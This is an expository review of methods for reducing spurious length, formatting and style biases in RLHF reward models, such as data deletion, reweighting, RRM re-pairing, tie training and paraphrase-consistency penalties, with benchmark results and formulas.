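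To measure the remaining bias, the researchers used 200 counterfactual pairs for each format. Before the deletion, the reward model preferred the bold version in 89% of the bold pairs and the list version in 92.5% of the list pairs. Afterwards, the figures were 49% and 52.5%. But accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, fell by 4 to 8 points in all four categories. They had already removed the test pairs in which only one response used the format, so accuracy did not fall just because the model stopped favoring that format.

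The deletion rule discards any pair in which one or both responses contain a list, regardless of why one response won, so it also removes comparisons between a correct and an incorrect answer. In this experiment, the discarded judgements came from GPT-4. In Chatbot Arena's human votes, 39% of the preferred responses contain a list, so the same rule would discard at least that share of the votes.

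Partial deletion is risky because a few one-sided pairs can restore the bias. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on data without lists, and it scored the version with a list higher in 51% of test pairs. They then added pairs in which the chosen response had a list and the rejected one was the same text without it. When these made up 0.14% of the data, at most about 100 pairs, the figure rose to 71.5%. At 0.7% it reached 77.5%. For bold type, adding 0.7% raised the share of test pairs in which the bold version scored higher from 57.5% to 88%.

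These pairs had an unusually strong effect because the two responses in each differed only in the list. Each pair therefore taught the model only to prefer lists, and no remaining pair taught it the opposite. Ordinary pairs that happen to contain a list would probably have a weaker effect, but a filter that misses one pair in a thousand may still not be good enough.

The researchers found a better compromise that keeps all the pairs. They trained a reward model with two outputs, one intended for quality and one for format, and penalised any correlation between the quality score and the amount of formatting. This reduced the preference for bold type to 50.5% and for lists to 53%, with little or no loss of accuracy. The labellers still have the same influence on the combined score, but the designer decides not to count the part explained by format.

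### Discounting labels that look wrong

Developers also weight pairs to reduce the effect of labelling errors. *DORM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that 19% to 37% of crowdworkers' preferences are noisy, and 20% to 40% in tasks such as summarization and dialogue. Such estimates can include both mistakes and honest disagreement, which the remedies often can't distinguish.

With the margins that Meta used for Llama 2, people with a slight preference lose relative influence. Label smoothing treats every label as possibly wrong. With an assumed error rate $\epsilon$, the loss for a pair becomes

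$$-(1-\epsilon)\log\sigma(d)-\epsilon\log\sigma(-d)$$

At $\epsilon = 0.1$, this loss is smallest at a gap of $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$, so training shrinks any larger gap. All labellers lose the same amount of influence. Label flipping is harsher because it counts a person's choice in favour of the response they rejected. One method from 2024 compares each label with a model's prediction and flips labels that conflict with it too strongly.

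A filter can also keep only the pairs whose two responses get clearly different scores from a reward model. *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) derives such a filter from the error in estimating the Bradley-Terry loss, and reports better reward models and policies with three open models. People's judgments on close cases then have no influence on training. The filter could also preserve a length bias, since Singhal and colleagues found that reward models' confident correct predictions usually favoured the longer response.

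DORM takes nearly the opposite view of close cases and gives them more weight. It starts by running a reward model several times on each response with random parts switched off. The variance of the predictions, $u$, measures the model's uncertainty. The distance between the average prediction and the label, divided by the range of the predictions, measures disagreement, $q$. The initial weight is

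$$\omega^0 = \exp(u - \gamma q)$$

where $\gamma$ sets the penalty for disagreement. A response on which the model is unsure gains weight, and one on which it confidently contradicts the label loses weight. In a check on 2,000 examples, those with artificially corrupted ratings had less uncertainty and more disagreement than genuinely close ones, as the formula assumes. But a person with unusual and stable preferences would also produce confident disagreement.

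DORM then adjusts the weights during training to find those that would make the resulting reward model do best on a separate validation set, with a penalty for moving far from $\omega^0$. To save computation, the experiments used one weight for each of five datasets instead of one for each example. The reward model also learned to predict ratings instead of ranking pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.

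Reweighting raised accuracy on RewardBench from 85.3% with ordinary training to 90.2%, even though the ordinary model also trained on the validation data. The initial weights alone raised it to only 86.4%, so most of the gain came from fitting the weights to the validation set. The people or models that labelled this set therefore have unusual power over how much everyone else's labels count. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that poor validation labels could lead to poor weights.

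During training, the weight of HelpSteer2, which people rated, rose from 0.26 to 0.32, while that of OpenAssistant2, another human-rated dataset, fell from 0.13 to 0.07. The weight of Magpie, a synthetic dataset, rose from 0.22 to 0.31, so human-rated data didn't consistently gain weight over synthetic data.

### Finding the pairs that carry a bias

A preference pair can train a reward model to rely on style even when the annotator labelled it sincerely. Two methods from 2026 are designed to find such pairs by measuring a reward model's behaviour. Both were evaluated on RM-Bench, which presents correct and incorrect answers in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with headings, lists or bold type. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in Easy comparisons, the styles match in Normal ones, and the incorrect answer is more elaborate in Hard ones. A model that relies on style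 does well on Easy and badly on Hard.

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) recalculates the weights throughout training. Before training, it uses fixed rules to produce up to four edited versions of each chosen response, or six for code. The rules remove formatting, repetition and filler, replace confident or flattering phrases with neutral ones, and shorten a response that is much longer than the rejected one. An edit is valid only if it keeps at least 55% of the original words in ordinary text, or 85% in mathematics, where it must also keep every number.

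At each training step, the current reward model scores the original pair and the edited versions. Let $d_{i,k}$ be the gap after edit $k$ and $K_i$ the number of valid edits. The sensitivity of the pair and its weight are

$$s_i = \frac{1}{K_i}\sum_k |d_i-d_{i,k}| + \frac{c}{K_i}\sum_k \mathbb{1}[d_{i,k}<0], \qquad \omega_i=\max(0.1,\;1-s_i)$$

The second sum counts the edits after which the rejected response scores higher, and $c$ sets the penalty for these reversals. Suppose the original gap is 0.8 and two edits change it to 0.5 and -0.1. The average change is 0.6, and one of the two edits puts the rejected response ahead. With $c = 0.2$ the sensitivity is 0.7, so the pair keeps a weight of 0.3. The floor of 0.1 ensures that no pair's weight falls to zero, and a pair without valid edits keeps its full weight. The edited texts are used only to measure sensitivity. Adding them as training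 pairs made the results slightly worse.

The team trained two reward models from the Qwen3 family, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences. On RM-Bench's Hard comparisons, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for the smaller model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for the larger one, with almost no change on Easy. On RewardBench 2, the smaller model gained 2.6 points and the larger one 0.1.

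Results depended heavily on when the weights were calculated. Calculating them once, before training, reduced the smaller model's Hard accuracy to 38.5%, below that of ordinary training. Calculating them once after a short warm-up also hurt performance, and results improved with more frequent recalculation. An untrained reward model has not yet learned to rely on style, so how the edits change its scores is a poor predictor of which pairs will later cause problems.

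DynaCF reduces the influence of people who chose a response partly for its layout, thoroughness or confident tone. If they valued those things, the method discounts a real preference. Because it edits only chosen responses, a person who preferred a formatted answer to a plain one can lose up to 90% of their influence, while a person who preferred the plain answer usually loses little, since there is less to strip out. DynaCF also penalizes a pair if the model scores the rejected response higher after the edit, even if it did so before the edit. A pair can therefore lose weight solely because the model's ranking already differed from the person's.

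In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) reweighted preference pairs without editing any responses. They used a trained reward model to calculate one fixed set of weights for the pairs, then trained a new model with those weights. They first trained Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, on 74,508 pairs from the Skywork collection. They then sampled many slightly altered versions of the trained model and recorded each version's loss on every training pair and on RM-Bench's three kinds of comparison.

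If the versions that fit a certain training pair better also tend to do better on the Hard comparisons, giving that pair more weight should improve Hard accuracy. The *susceptibility* of benchmark loss $\phi_k$ to pair $j$ expresses this as a covariance over the sampled versions,

$$\chi_{kj} = -\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi_k,\; \ell_j-\bar\ell\,\big)$$

where $\ell_j$ is the loss on pair $j$ and $\bar\ell$ the average loss over all pairs. A negative value means that more weight on the pair should lower the benchmark loss. The researchers then chose a target $t = (2,-1,-2)$, which means a higher loss on Easy and a lower one on Normal and Hard. The weights are

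$$\omega_j = 1+\alpha\,(\chi^{+}t)_j$$

where $\chi^{+}$, the pseudo-inverse of the matrix of susceptibilities, gives the smallest overall change in the weights that should move the three losses in these proportions, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The theory covers small changes, but the changes here were large, so it supplies only a direction. That the direction still works is an experimental result.

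On RM-Bench, Hard accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, Easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, and overall accuracy stayed about the same. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 1.4 points. The method shifted errors from Hard comparisons to Easy ones, as the target specified. Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure success, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so neither benchmark is a fully independent test.

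Some weights came out negative. For these pairs, the team swapped the chosen and rejected responses and used the weight's absolute value. This gave 5.3% of the pairs, nearly 4,000, rule-assigned labels that contradict the original ones. Swapping also has a stronger effect than keeping the negative weight would. If the model scores the originally chosen response 3 points higher, the original label pushes with a strength of 0.05, and a negative weight would only reverse the direction of that push. The swapped label pushes in the reversed direction with a strength of 0.95.

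The team used the weights to trace one serious side effect. RM-Bench includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, where the correct response is to help. On the Easy versions of these comparisons, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. The team found 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. Their average weight was only 0.27, and the method had reversed more than a quarter of them. In one, the user wanted a story in which two characters put out a campfire, and the rejected response refused to describe it.

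Resetting these weights to 1 restored accuracy to 83.0% without reducing the gain on Hard. The method had given less weight to labels that favoured helping over needless refusal, largely because helping takes more words than refusing. Singhal and colleagues saw a related pattern in a reward model for harmlessness, which tended to give longer responses lower scores, perhaps because a short refusal is often harmless.

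Setting separate targets for five types of prompt avoided most of this damage. Hard accuracy rose by 10.2 points, and Easy accuracy on the harmless requests fell by only 1.7 points. But accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 4.3 points, and the method reversed 18.1% of the labels.

The weights reflect more than length. The team also tried lowering each pair's weight in proportion to the chosen response's length advantage, scaled to match the original weights. Hard accuracy rose to 72.0%, but Easy accuracy fell to 46.3% and RewardBench 2 fell by 9.4 points. At this scale the formula makes many weights negative, so a gentler length rule might have done better.

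Calculating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on high-end GPUs. The resulting weights can be reused on related models. They raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points on Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 on Gemma 2 27B, but only 2.8 on Llama 3.1 8B.

Few of the labels came directly from people. HelpSteer2, which has human ratings, supplied about 9% of the pairs. Its average weight under the simpler target was 0.89, compared with 0.97 for the whole collection. OffsetBias, a dataset built to counter biases in judge models, gained weight relative to the rest, but its weight fell from 0.16 to 0.06 in DORM, which optimised for accuracy on its validation set.

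## What is gained by re-pairing responses and adding ties?

Reweighting only changes how much existing comparisons count. If a dataset has no pairs in which a short, correct answer competes with a long, wrong one, reweighting cannot add them. Developers can create new comparisons without writing any text by pairing existing responses in new combinations. A rule assigns the labels for these new pairs, so the method works only as well as the rule matches what people would have chosen.

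### Re-pairing across prompts

The random re-pairing that Singhal and colleagues tried adds one pair for every four original ones. RRM, short for "robust reward model", adds far more. Liu and colleagues shuffle the whole dataset twice to match each prompt with two random others. The question about the South African president might be grouped with a question about storing bread and a request for a poem. Each prompt has a chosen and a rejected response, so the group has six responses, which form 15 pairs for the question about the president.

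| Responses compared | Pairs | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The two answers about the president | 1 | The original choice |
| The chosen answer about the president and an off-topic response | 4 | The answer about the president wins |
| The rejected answer about the president and an off-topic response | 4 | The answer about the president wins |
| Two off-topic responses | 6 | Tie |

For a tie, training aims at a probability of 0.5. If $d$ is the score gap between the two responses, the loss is

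$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(d)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-d)$$

which is smallest at $d = 0$. This is the label-smoothing loss with an assumed error rate of one half. RRM's reward model reads both responses at once and outputs a probability instead of two separate scores, but the target is the same.

In the eight pairs with one off-topic response, length, bold type and stock opening phrases do not predict the winner. Across the whole dataset, each response wins four of these pairs, on its own prompt, and loses four, on other prompts, whether it won or lost its original comparison. Any property of the text alone is therefore equally common in winners and losers, so a model that counts words would get these labels right only by chance. To do better, it has to check whether the response fits the prompt.

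Liu and colleagues offer a proof that training on the enlarged dataset removes the causal effect of features that don't depend on the prompt. But the proof relies on the added pairs, and the dataset still contains the original pairs with their original bias. A flexible model could first check whether the responses fit the prompt, and judge by length only when both do. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the bias disappears in practice.

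Most of the new pairs are too easy to teach a reward model much. The team trained an ordinary reward model on about 700,000 original pairs and ran it on a random half of the new ones. They kept a pair only if the model's predicted probability differed from the rule-assigned label by at least 0.2. A tie, for example, was kept only if the model gave one of the two off-topic responses a probability of at least 0.7. About 1.7 million of the 4.9 million pairs tested passed, which brought the training set to 2.4 million examples, including the original pairs.

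This filter upsets the exact balance between winners and losers. If the ordinary model tends to give longer responses higher scores, its mistakes are mostly on pairs in which the off-topic response is longer, and the filter keeps those pairs. The chosen response was longer in about 60% of the original pairs, but in the enlarged data chosen responses were shorter than rejected ones on average.

Rules assign the labels for about 70% of RRM's final training examples. The rest keep the labels of the original pairs. The largest source of those pairs is UltraFeedback, which uses GPT-4's scores, and only about a third come from datasets built on human choices, ratings or votes. Human judgements therefore determine the labels of roughly a tenth of the final examples.

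### What the added pairs changed

Liu and colleagues trained reward models from two sizes of Gemma 2 and tested them on RewardBench. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| RewardBench category | Ordinary, 9B | RRM, 9B | Ordinary, 2B | RRM, 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.77 | 96.51 | 96.49 | 97.21 |
| Chat Hard | 51.54 | 65.57 | 42.54 | 49.01 |
| Safety | 78.54 | 83.90 | 72.70 | 72.71 |
| Reasoning | 94.58 | 90.62 | 72.30 | 70.08 |
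| Average | 80.61 | 84.15 | 71.01 | 72.25 |

The larger model's average rose by 3.5 points, entirely because of gains on Chat Hard and Safety. The smaller model's average rose much less. Reasoning scores fell for both models, which is a drawback for anyone who wants a reward model to judge mathematics or code.

The team then used the larger reward models to improve the responses of Gemma 2 9B itself, by best-of-N sampling or by DPO. For DPO, the model wrote five responses to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best and the worst as a preference pair. The next table compares the resulting responses with GPT-4's on AlpacaEval 2. It includes ODIN, an earlier method that trains separate outputs for quality and length.

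| Reward model and method | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, best-of-8 | 36.87% | 50.14% | 3,072 |
| RRM, best-of-8 | 47.68% | 53.19% | 1,770 |
| Ordinary, best-of-64 | 40.52% | 57.62% | 2,992 |
| RRM, best-of-64 | 62.82% | 63.03% | 1,770 |
| Ordinary, DPO | 33.46% | 41.07% | 2,416 |
| ODIN, DPO | 48.29% | 37.13% | 1,559 |
| RRM, DPO | 52.49% | 43.31% | 1,723 |
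| RRM without ties, DPO | 51.73% | 43.24% | 1,722 |

With DPO, RRM raised the length-controlled win rate by 19 points but the plain win rate by only 2. The two policies' answers won about equally often, and RRM's were 29% shorter. That is useful, but most of the 19-point gain comes from the adjustment for length. The best-of-64 result is stronger because the plain win rate rose by more than 5 points while the answers became 41% shorter.

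The ties contributed almost nothing. Without them, the length-controlled win rate fell by less than a point, and the score on MT-Bench, a test with two-turn conversations, rose from 8.31 to 8.44. The benefit must come mainly from pairing on-topic responses with off-topic ones. These pairs already balance every feature of the text, which may leave little for the ties to correct.

Besides length, the team tested an artificial feature. It added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen responses in the training data and to none of the rejected ones, so any response with the phrase was always the chosen one. It then trained both kinds of reward model on this data. To test them, it inserted the phrase at random into 5% to 50% of newly sampled responses and had each reward model pick the best of 8 or 64.

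A reward model that ignored the phrase would pick responses containing it at about the rate at which it was randomly added. RRM picked them less often than the ordinary model did, and a similar test with a planted emoji had the same result. The developer did not have to specify the phrase or emoji in advance. This is the method's main advantage over balancing by length or deleting lists, which work only on features the developer has already identified.

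### Is an on-topic response always better?

RRM's labels depend on the assumption that even a rejected response is acceptable for its own prompt. Liu and colleagues justify this by noting that a language model usually wrote the response to answer that prompt. The assumption is reasonable for most pairs, since someone who asks about the president is better served by a mediocre answer about the president than by an excellent one about bread.

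The assumption fails when the rejected response is harmful. If someone asks how to hurt a neighbour and the rejected response explains how, RRM creates four pairs that label those instructions as better than an irrelevant but harmless response. It can also label a safe and an unsafe response as a tie because both were written for other prompts. Liu and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest screening the added pairs with a safety model or AI feedback. In their tests, accuracy on Safety rose or stayed the same, so any damage from these pairs did not outweigh the gains.

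Some responses fit many prompts. For example, a polite refusal of one dangerous request is usually a good answer to another. But if the shuffle pairs that refusal with the second request, RRM labels it worse than whatever a model wrote for that request, even if that response fully complies.

More fundamentally, the method treats everything that doesn't depend on the prompt as an artefact. That includes length and bold type, but also clear writing, courtesy, working code and valid proofs. A reader can tell that a program crashes without knowing what its user asked for. When RRM labels a working program and a broken one as a tie because neither answers a prompt about bread, it trains the reward model to give less weight to whether code works. Liu and colleagues suspect that something similar explains the smaller model's losses, since the quality of reasoning is partly visible without the prompt,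 but they did not test this.

Some biases, however, depend on the prompt. Whether a response flatters the user depends on the opinion expressed in the prompt, so moving the response to another prompt removes the flattery along with the relevance. The added pairs therefore don't train the reward model to stop rewarding agreement, which makes RRM better suited to reducing stylistic biases than sycophancy.

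### Ties between responses of equal value

RRM's ties did little, but a tie can target a spurious feature precisely if the two responses are equally good and differ only in that feature. Moya and colleagues, whose theory of mean bias and leakage explains how spurious features gain weight, propose adding such pairs and call the method tie training. In a lay summary, they give the example of two responses marked equally good although one is longer or more agreeable.

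Ties can be trained on with the usual DPO or reward-model loss, after a coin flip decides which response to mark as chosen. Suppose the model scores the longer of two equally good answers 2 points higher. Marking the longer answer as chosen widens the gap with a strength of 0.12, while marking it as rejected narrows the gap with a strength of 0.88. Over many ties, the gap therefore shrinks until it reaches zero. Pairs in which the shorter answer is always chosen have no such stopping point and can push the reward model into penalizing length.

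The random labels also matter for the theory. Because each response is equally likely to win, ties add nothing to $\mu$, the average feature difference between chosen and rejected responses. They add only to the second-moment matrix $\Sigma$, and only in the entries for spurious features. If $\alpha$ is the share of ordinary pairs in the training data and $\Sigma_{\text{tie}}$ the second-moment matrix of the ties, the learned weights become

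$$\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\left(\Sigma+\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\Sigma_{\text{tie}}\right)^{-1}\mu$$

In the earlier example with one true and one spurious feature, the average differences were 0.05 and 0.03, both variances were 1 and the cross-moment was 0.4. Now let ties make up 25% of the data, with a variance of 5 in the spurious feature. Its entry in the matrix grows from 1 to $1 + 5/3 \approx 2.67$, and the weights are

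$$\theta_{\text{true}} = \frac{2\,(2.67\times 0.05 - 0.4\times 0.03)}{2.67-0.4^2}\approx 0.097, \qquad \theta_{\text{spurious}} = \frac{2\,(0.03-0.4\times 0.05)}{2.67-0.4^2}\approx 0.008$$

The spurious weight falls by two-thirds, from 0.024 to 0.008, and the true weight rises from 0.090 to 0.097 because the true feature now accounts for some of the original choices previously attributed to the spurious one. If the spurious feature later became more common in worse responses, with an average difference of -0.03, the average score gap would shrink by about 9%, compared with 27% without ties.

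The same arithmetic shows why the two responses must be equally good. Suppose the tied responses differed in both features in the same proportions as ordinary pairs do, but five times as strongly, so that $\Sigma_{\text{tie}} = 5\,\Sigma$. Both weights would shrink to 37.5% of their original values, 0.034 for the true feature and 0.009 for the spurious one. Every score gap would be smaller, but the reward model would rank responses as before. Ties help only to the extent that they vary more in the spurious feature than in the true one.

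Moya and colleagues tested the formula in simulations with five true and five spurious features, and the weights shrank about as much as it predicts. Their general guarantee needs an extra condition, which rules out sets of ties that strengthen the pull towards spurious features through correlations among those features. Ties also directly shrink only the weights on features that differ between the tied responses, so ties that vary length but keep formatting fixed affect the weight on formatting only indirectly.

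In the neural-network simulation with the spurious relation reversed, making a quarter of the data ties raised accuracy from about 25% to about 70%. The benefit was hard to see in small datasets, where errors from having too few examples dominate.

The team also added ties to its hotel experiment, choosing pairs of hotels that were almost equal in quality but differed as much as possible in irrelevant details such as lobby size.

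| Relation between the irrelevant details and quality | Ordinary DPO | With ties |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 92.25% | 92.40% |
| None | 74.00% | 82.85% |
| Reversed | 64.20% | 86.70% |

Adding ties raised accuracy by 22.5 points when the relation was reversed, without lowering it when the relation held. This shows that the method can work in a language model, under conditions well outside those the theory assumes. But the experiment used no human judgements. The researchers had written the formula for a hotel's quality, so they could calculate which hotels were equal, which a developer can't do with real preference data.

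### Which ties to use

A developer with a large pool of ties may not want to train on all of them, and many would have little effect. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, start from the observation that a tie changes a model only if the model scores the two responses differently. With $\beta = 1$, the average push from a tie with a score gap of $d$ is

$$\tfrac12\tanh\!\left(\tfrac{d}{2}\right)$$

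which is 0.38 for a gap of 2 and 0.05 for a gap of 0.2. A tie that the model already treats as equal pushes with no force at all.

A tie's effect depends on more than the size of the push. When training lowers the weight of one feature, the other weights readjust, so some ties increase the model's total reliance on spurious features. The paper derives a formula for each tie's effect that involves the curvature of the loss. In a model simple enough for an exact calculation, the formula correctly predicted whether a single tie would help or harm in 99.8% of cases. For a language model, the calculation is approximate and takes a lot of computation, so the team also tried a simpler method, which picks the ties with the largest score gaps. If the ties' feature differences follow a bell curve shaped like that of the ordinary pairs, this is the best rule on average among those that use only the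 gaps.

The team compared the rules on two tasks with Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, using 5,000 ordinary pairs and a pool of 2,000 ties. The first task was a new version of the hotel task, in which each tie paired a hotel with a copy that had different irrelevant details. For the second, they took pairs of safe and unsafe responses from a public safety dataset, always marked the safe one as chosen, and inserted small blue diamond emojis into both. The safe response nearly always got more diamonds. Each tie paired a safe response with the same text without diamonds.

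The table shows accuracy on test pairs in which the irrelevant details or diamonds no longer had any relation to the right answer.

| Task | No ties | 500 random ties | 500 ties with the largest gaps | All 2,000 ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 73.4% | 85.7% | 92.9% | 95.8% |
| Diamonds | 71.1% | 77.5% | 81.3% | 84.0% |

Selecting ties by score gap gave most of the benefit of the full pool with a quarter of the ties. On hotels with the relation reversed, accuracy was 30.5% without ties, 74.6% with 500 random ties and 92.1% with 500 selected ones. The rule that needs little compute did about as well as the compute-heavy formula on hotels and better on diamonds. Selection also did better in a single run with Qwen3 4B, a larger model from another family.

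Removing the shortcut can lower accuracy on test data where the shortcut still works. With all the ties added, accuracy on test pairs where diamonds still marked the safe response fell from 96.1% to 92.6%, but it did not fall on hotels.

For the main results, the team trained a new model from the start on the ordinary pairs and the ties together. Continuing to train a model that had already learned the shortcut worked better with only 100 ties but much worse with all 2,000. Higher accuracy also didn't mean that continued training had made the model less sensitive to irrelevant details. On hotels, continued training with all the ties raised accuracy from 73.4% to 86.9%, but the average squared score gap between hotels that differed only in those details rose from 27.4 to 32.8. After training from the start, the gap was 0.48.

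RRM's filter already does a rough version of this selection, since it drops off-topic ties when the ordinary reward model scores the two responses nearly equally. However, the theory behind tie selection doesn't cover off-topic ties, because responses to different prompts usually differ in substance as well as style. The original tie-training paper suggested pairs from other prompts as an option for developers who can't name the spurious feature. The later paper leaves open whether such pairs would work.

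Selecting tied pairs by score gap carries a risk that these experiments could not test. A large gap means that the model gives very different scores to two responses labelled as equal. In the hotel and diamond tasks, the responses were equal by construction, so a large gap always exposed a shortcut. In a pool with some wrong tie labels, the model's scores may be right, and the rule would favour pairs in which one response really is better. DORM, a reweighting method that treats confident disagreement between the model's scores and a label as a sign that the label is wrong, would give such pairs less weight.

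### Who can tell that two responses are equal?

In an online discussion of tie training, a reader asked how it could help when a model learns to produce what looks good to a fallible judge instead of what is good. The right ties would pair responses that are equally good but look different in quality, and nobody can observe real quality directly. The best available substitute is a more careful judgement. If a quick impression had a correlation of 0.8 with real quality and a careful review had one of 0.95, but both tended to make the same mistakes, ties based on the careful review would still contain those shared mistakes.

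One of the method's developers agreed that if careful review is the best judgement available, tie training can't make a model judge better than a careful reviewer. It can still reduce the weight a model gives to features that impress a hasty judge but not a careful one, and to any other spurious features that differ between tied responses. The method is meant for models that learn spurious features from correct labels, and it does not fix incorrect labels.

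A developer who can find nearly equal responses could also ask annotators which one is slightly better and use their answers as ordinary labels. The method's developers advise against this because length or polish can most easily sway judgements between near-equals. If annotators chose the longer response even slightly more often, the new pairs would add to the bias. Labelling the pairs by coin flip avoids this because the labels don't depend on length.

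Annotators can also supply ties, and some already do, but developers discard them. *HelpSteer2-Preference*, for example, excludes pairs for which the annotators' average preference was close to zero. Keeping such pairs and giving them random labels would take little extra work. But an average near zero can also mean that half the annotators strongly preferred one response and half the other, and treating the pair as a tie would then wrongly imply that they were indifferent.

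Even a sincere tie may preserve annotators' preference for length. If annotators value detail, they may call a long answer with a small error and a short, correct answer equally good. Training on that tie teaches the reward model that the extra detail makes up for the error. To remove the preference for length, the designer needs ties between answers that are equally correct but differ in length. Annotators who value detail would not call those answers equal, so the designer has to assign the label.

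## What do paraphrased and truncated responses teach a reward model?

Paraphrasing and truncation, unlike re-pairing and ties, change the text of the responses while keeping the annotator's original label. Developers who use them assume that the annotator would have made the same choice after the edit, but they rarely check.

Paraphrasing changes the wording and tries to keep the content, while truncation keeps the opening word for word and deletes the rest.

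### Two uses of a paraphrase

The simpler way to use paraphrases is to paraphrase both responses in a pair and add the result as a new pair with the old label. The person's choice then counts twice, and wording that happened to distinguish the two originals predicts the label less reliably. Features that the paraphrases keep still predict it as well as before. For example, if the chosen response was longer, its paraphrase is probably longer too, so the added pair repeats the length bias.

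The other use is to penalise the reward model for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, compared the two. They trained on the human ratings in HelpSteer2 instead of on pairs, so each response $y$ came with a target score $s$, and a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters wrote its paraphrase $\tilde y$. Adding the paraphrases as extra data gives the loss

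$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2+\big(r(x,\tilde y)-s\big)^2$$

and penalising the difference gives

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

Suppose a person rated a response 3, and the model scores it 2.8 but its paraphrase 2.2. The first loss pushes both scores up towards 3. The second, with $\alpha = 10$ as in the experiments, pulls the two scores together with a strength of 12, while the rating pulls the original's score up with a strength of only 0.4. So at first, training pushes the original's score down, away from the person's rating. A model that could fit the data perfectly would end with both scores at 3 under either loss, but under the second, a model that can't will match the person's ratings less closely in order to score the two versions more alike.

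The penalty works much like labeling a response and its paraphrase as a tie. For a small score gap $d$, the loss for a tie is about $\ln 2 + d^2/8$, which, like the penalty, grows with the square of the gap. Nobody compared the two versions, so this part of the training signal comes from the designer's rule that a paraphrase is as good as the original.

### What the consistency penalty changed

Wu and colleagues tested reward models by editing RewardBench's prompts and responses in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. The edits include adding quotation marks or meaningless phrases, introducing typos, paraphrasing the text, and making changes specific to code, mathematics or safety prompts. Ten leading reward models all lost accuracy, in many cases falling below chance. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the final answer is always in a box in the correct solution and under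 a heading in the incorrect one. Swapping the two formats could reduce accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

The team then tested its own reward models. The table shows their accuracy (%) on the original inputs, then on the edited ones.

| RewardBench category | Ordinary training | Paraphrases added | Differences penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3 | 93.0 → 80.8 | 90.5 → 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 → 54.1 | 67.5 → 54.6 | 66.4 → 57.7 |
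| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3 | 79.8 → 72.6 | 78.9 → 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 65.9 | 85.2 → 67.0 | 84.9 → 69.1 |

The penalty roughly halved the accuracy drop on Chat, from 15.3 points to 7.9, but 3.1 points of that improvement came from lower accuracy on the original inputs. On Safety, accuracy fell on both kinds of input, and the drop shrank only because accuracy fell more on the original ones. Wu and colleagues argue that accuracy on edited inputs is the better measure of quality, because reward models may have overfitted to the original benchmark. By that measure, the penalty helped in three of the four categories.

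Most of the penalty's benefit came on edits that the model had never trained on, such as typos and added text. The drop caused by paraphrasing shrank from 5.0 points to 1.4 on Chat, but hardly changed on Chat Hard and grew slightly on Reasoning. The penalty seems to have made the scores less sensitive to surface changes in general.

The team also used the reward models for best-of-64 sampling and for training a policy on the selected responses. A judge model preferred the results of the penalised reward model to those of the ordinary one in up to 59% of comparisons. It still preferred them in 52% to 58% of comparisons when the two responses differed by at most three tokens, so length does not explain the preference. However, the judge was the same Llama model that wrote the paraphrases, and no people rated the responses.

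### What a paraphrase can erase

Wu and colleagues instructed the Llama model to keep the style and leave the meaning completely unchanged, but one of their examples loses a little of the meaning. The model rewrote "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins" as a sentence that begins "The ocean is home to a variety of creatures" and then gives the same list. The new version is wordier and omits that these animals are common.

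Paraphrasing a response is sometimes harmless, but it can also remove the reason an annotator chose it. Changing "this may help" to "this helps" removes a hedge that the annotator may have preferred. A formal paraphrase of a warm reply to someone in distress removes the warmth. In a poem, a quotation or a contract clause, the exact wording may be what the user asked for. If one model paraphrases both responses, it can also give them the same tone. When the annotator's choice depended on tone, the reward model then learns to link that choice to whatever differences remain.

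The penalty has a more direct effect because it trains the reward model to score hedged and unhedged claims alike if paraphrases regularly lose their hedges. The team left mathematics and code out of its paraphrasing test and checked a small number of the machine-made edits by hand, but it did not measure how often those edits lost something that people cared about.

Common words can affect which response a reward model prefers. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) removed the most frequent tokens from responses in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, then scored the responses with an existing reward model. The model's agreement with the human labels fell from 67.8% to 61.4%, a loss of about a third of its advantage over the 50% expected from guessing. The paper emphasises how much signal the rarer words retain. Deleting common words also breaks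 sentences, so not all of the fall reflects lost meaning.

A reward model that gave every response the same score would be perfectly consistent across paraphrases, but useless. In *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) had earlier tested whether reward models can detect when a small change in wording changes the meaning. Their benchmark, Contrast Instructions, pairs similar prompts that need different answers. In one pair, the first prompt asks for the three primary colours in subtractive colour models (cyan, magenta and yellow) and the second for those in additive models (red, green and blue).

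The benchmark uses pairs of similar prompts, each with its own answer. The first test checks whether a reward model scores the right answer to a prompt higher than the other prompt's answer. The second checks whether it scores an answer higher with its own prompt than with the similar one. Models built on Llama 7B were right in 53.6% of cases on the first test and 49.4% on the second, where guessing would give 50%. The majority vote of three of the researchers was right in about 82% of cases on both tests.

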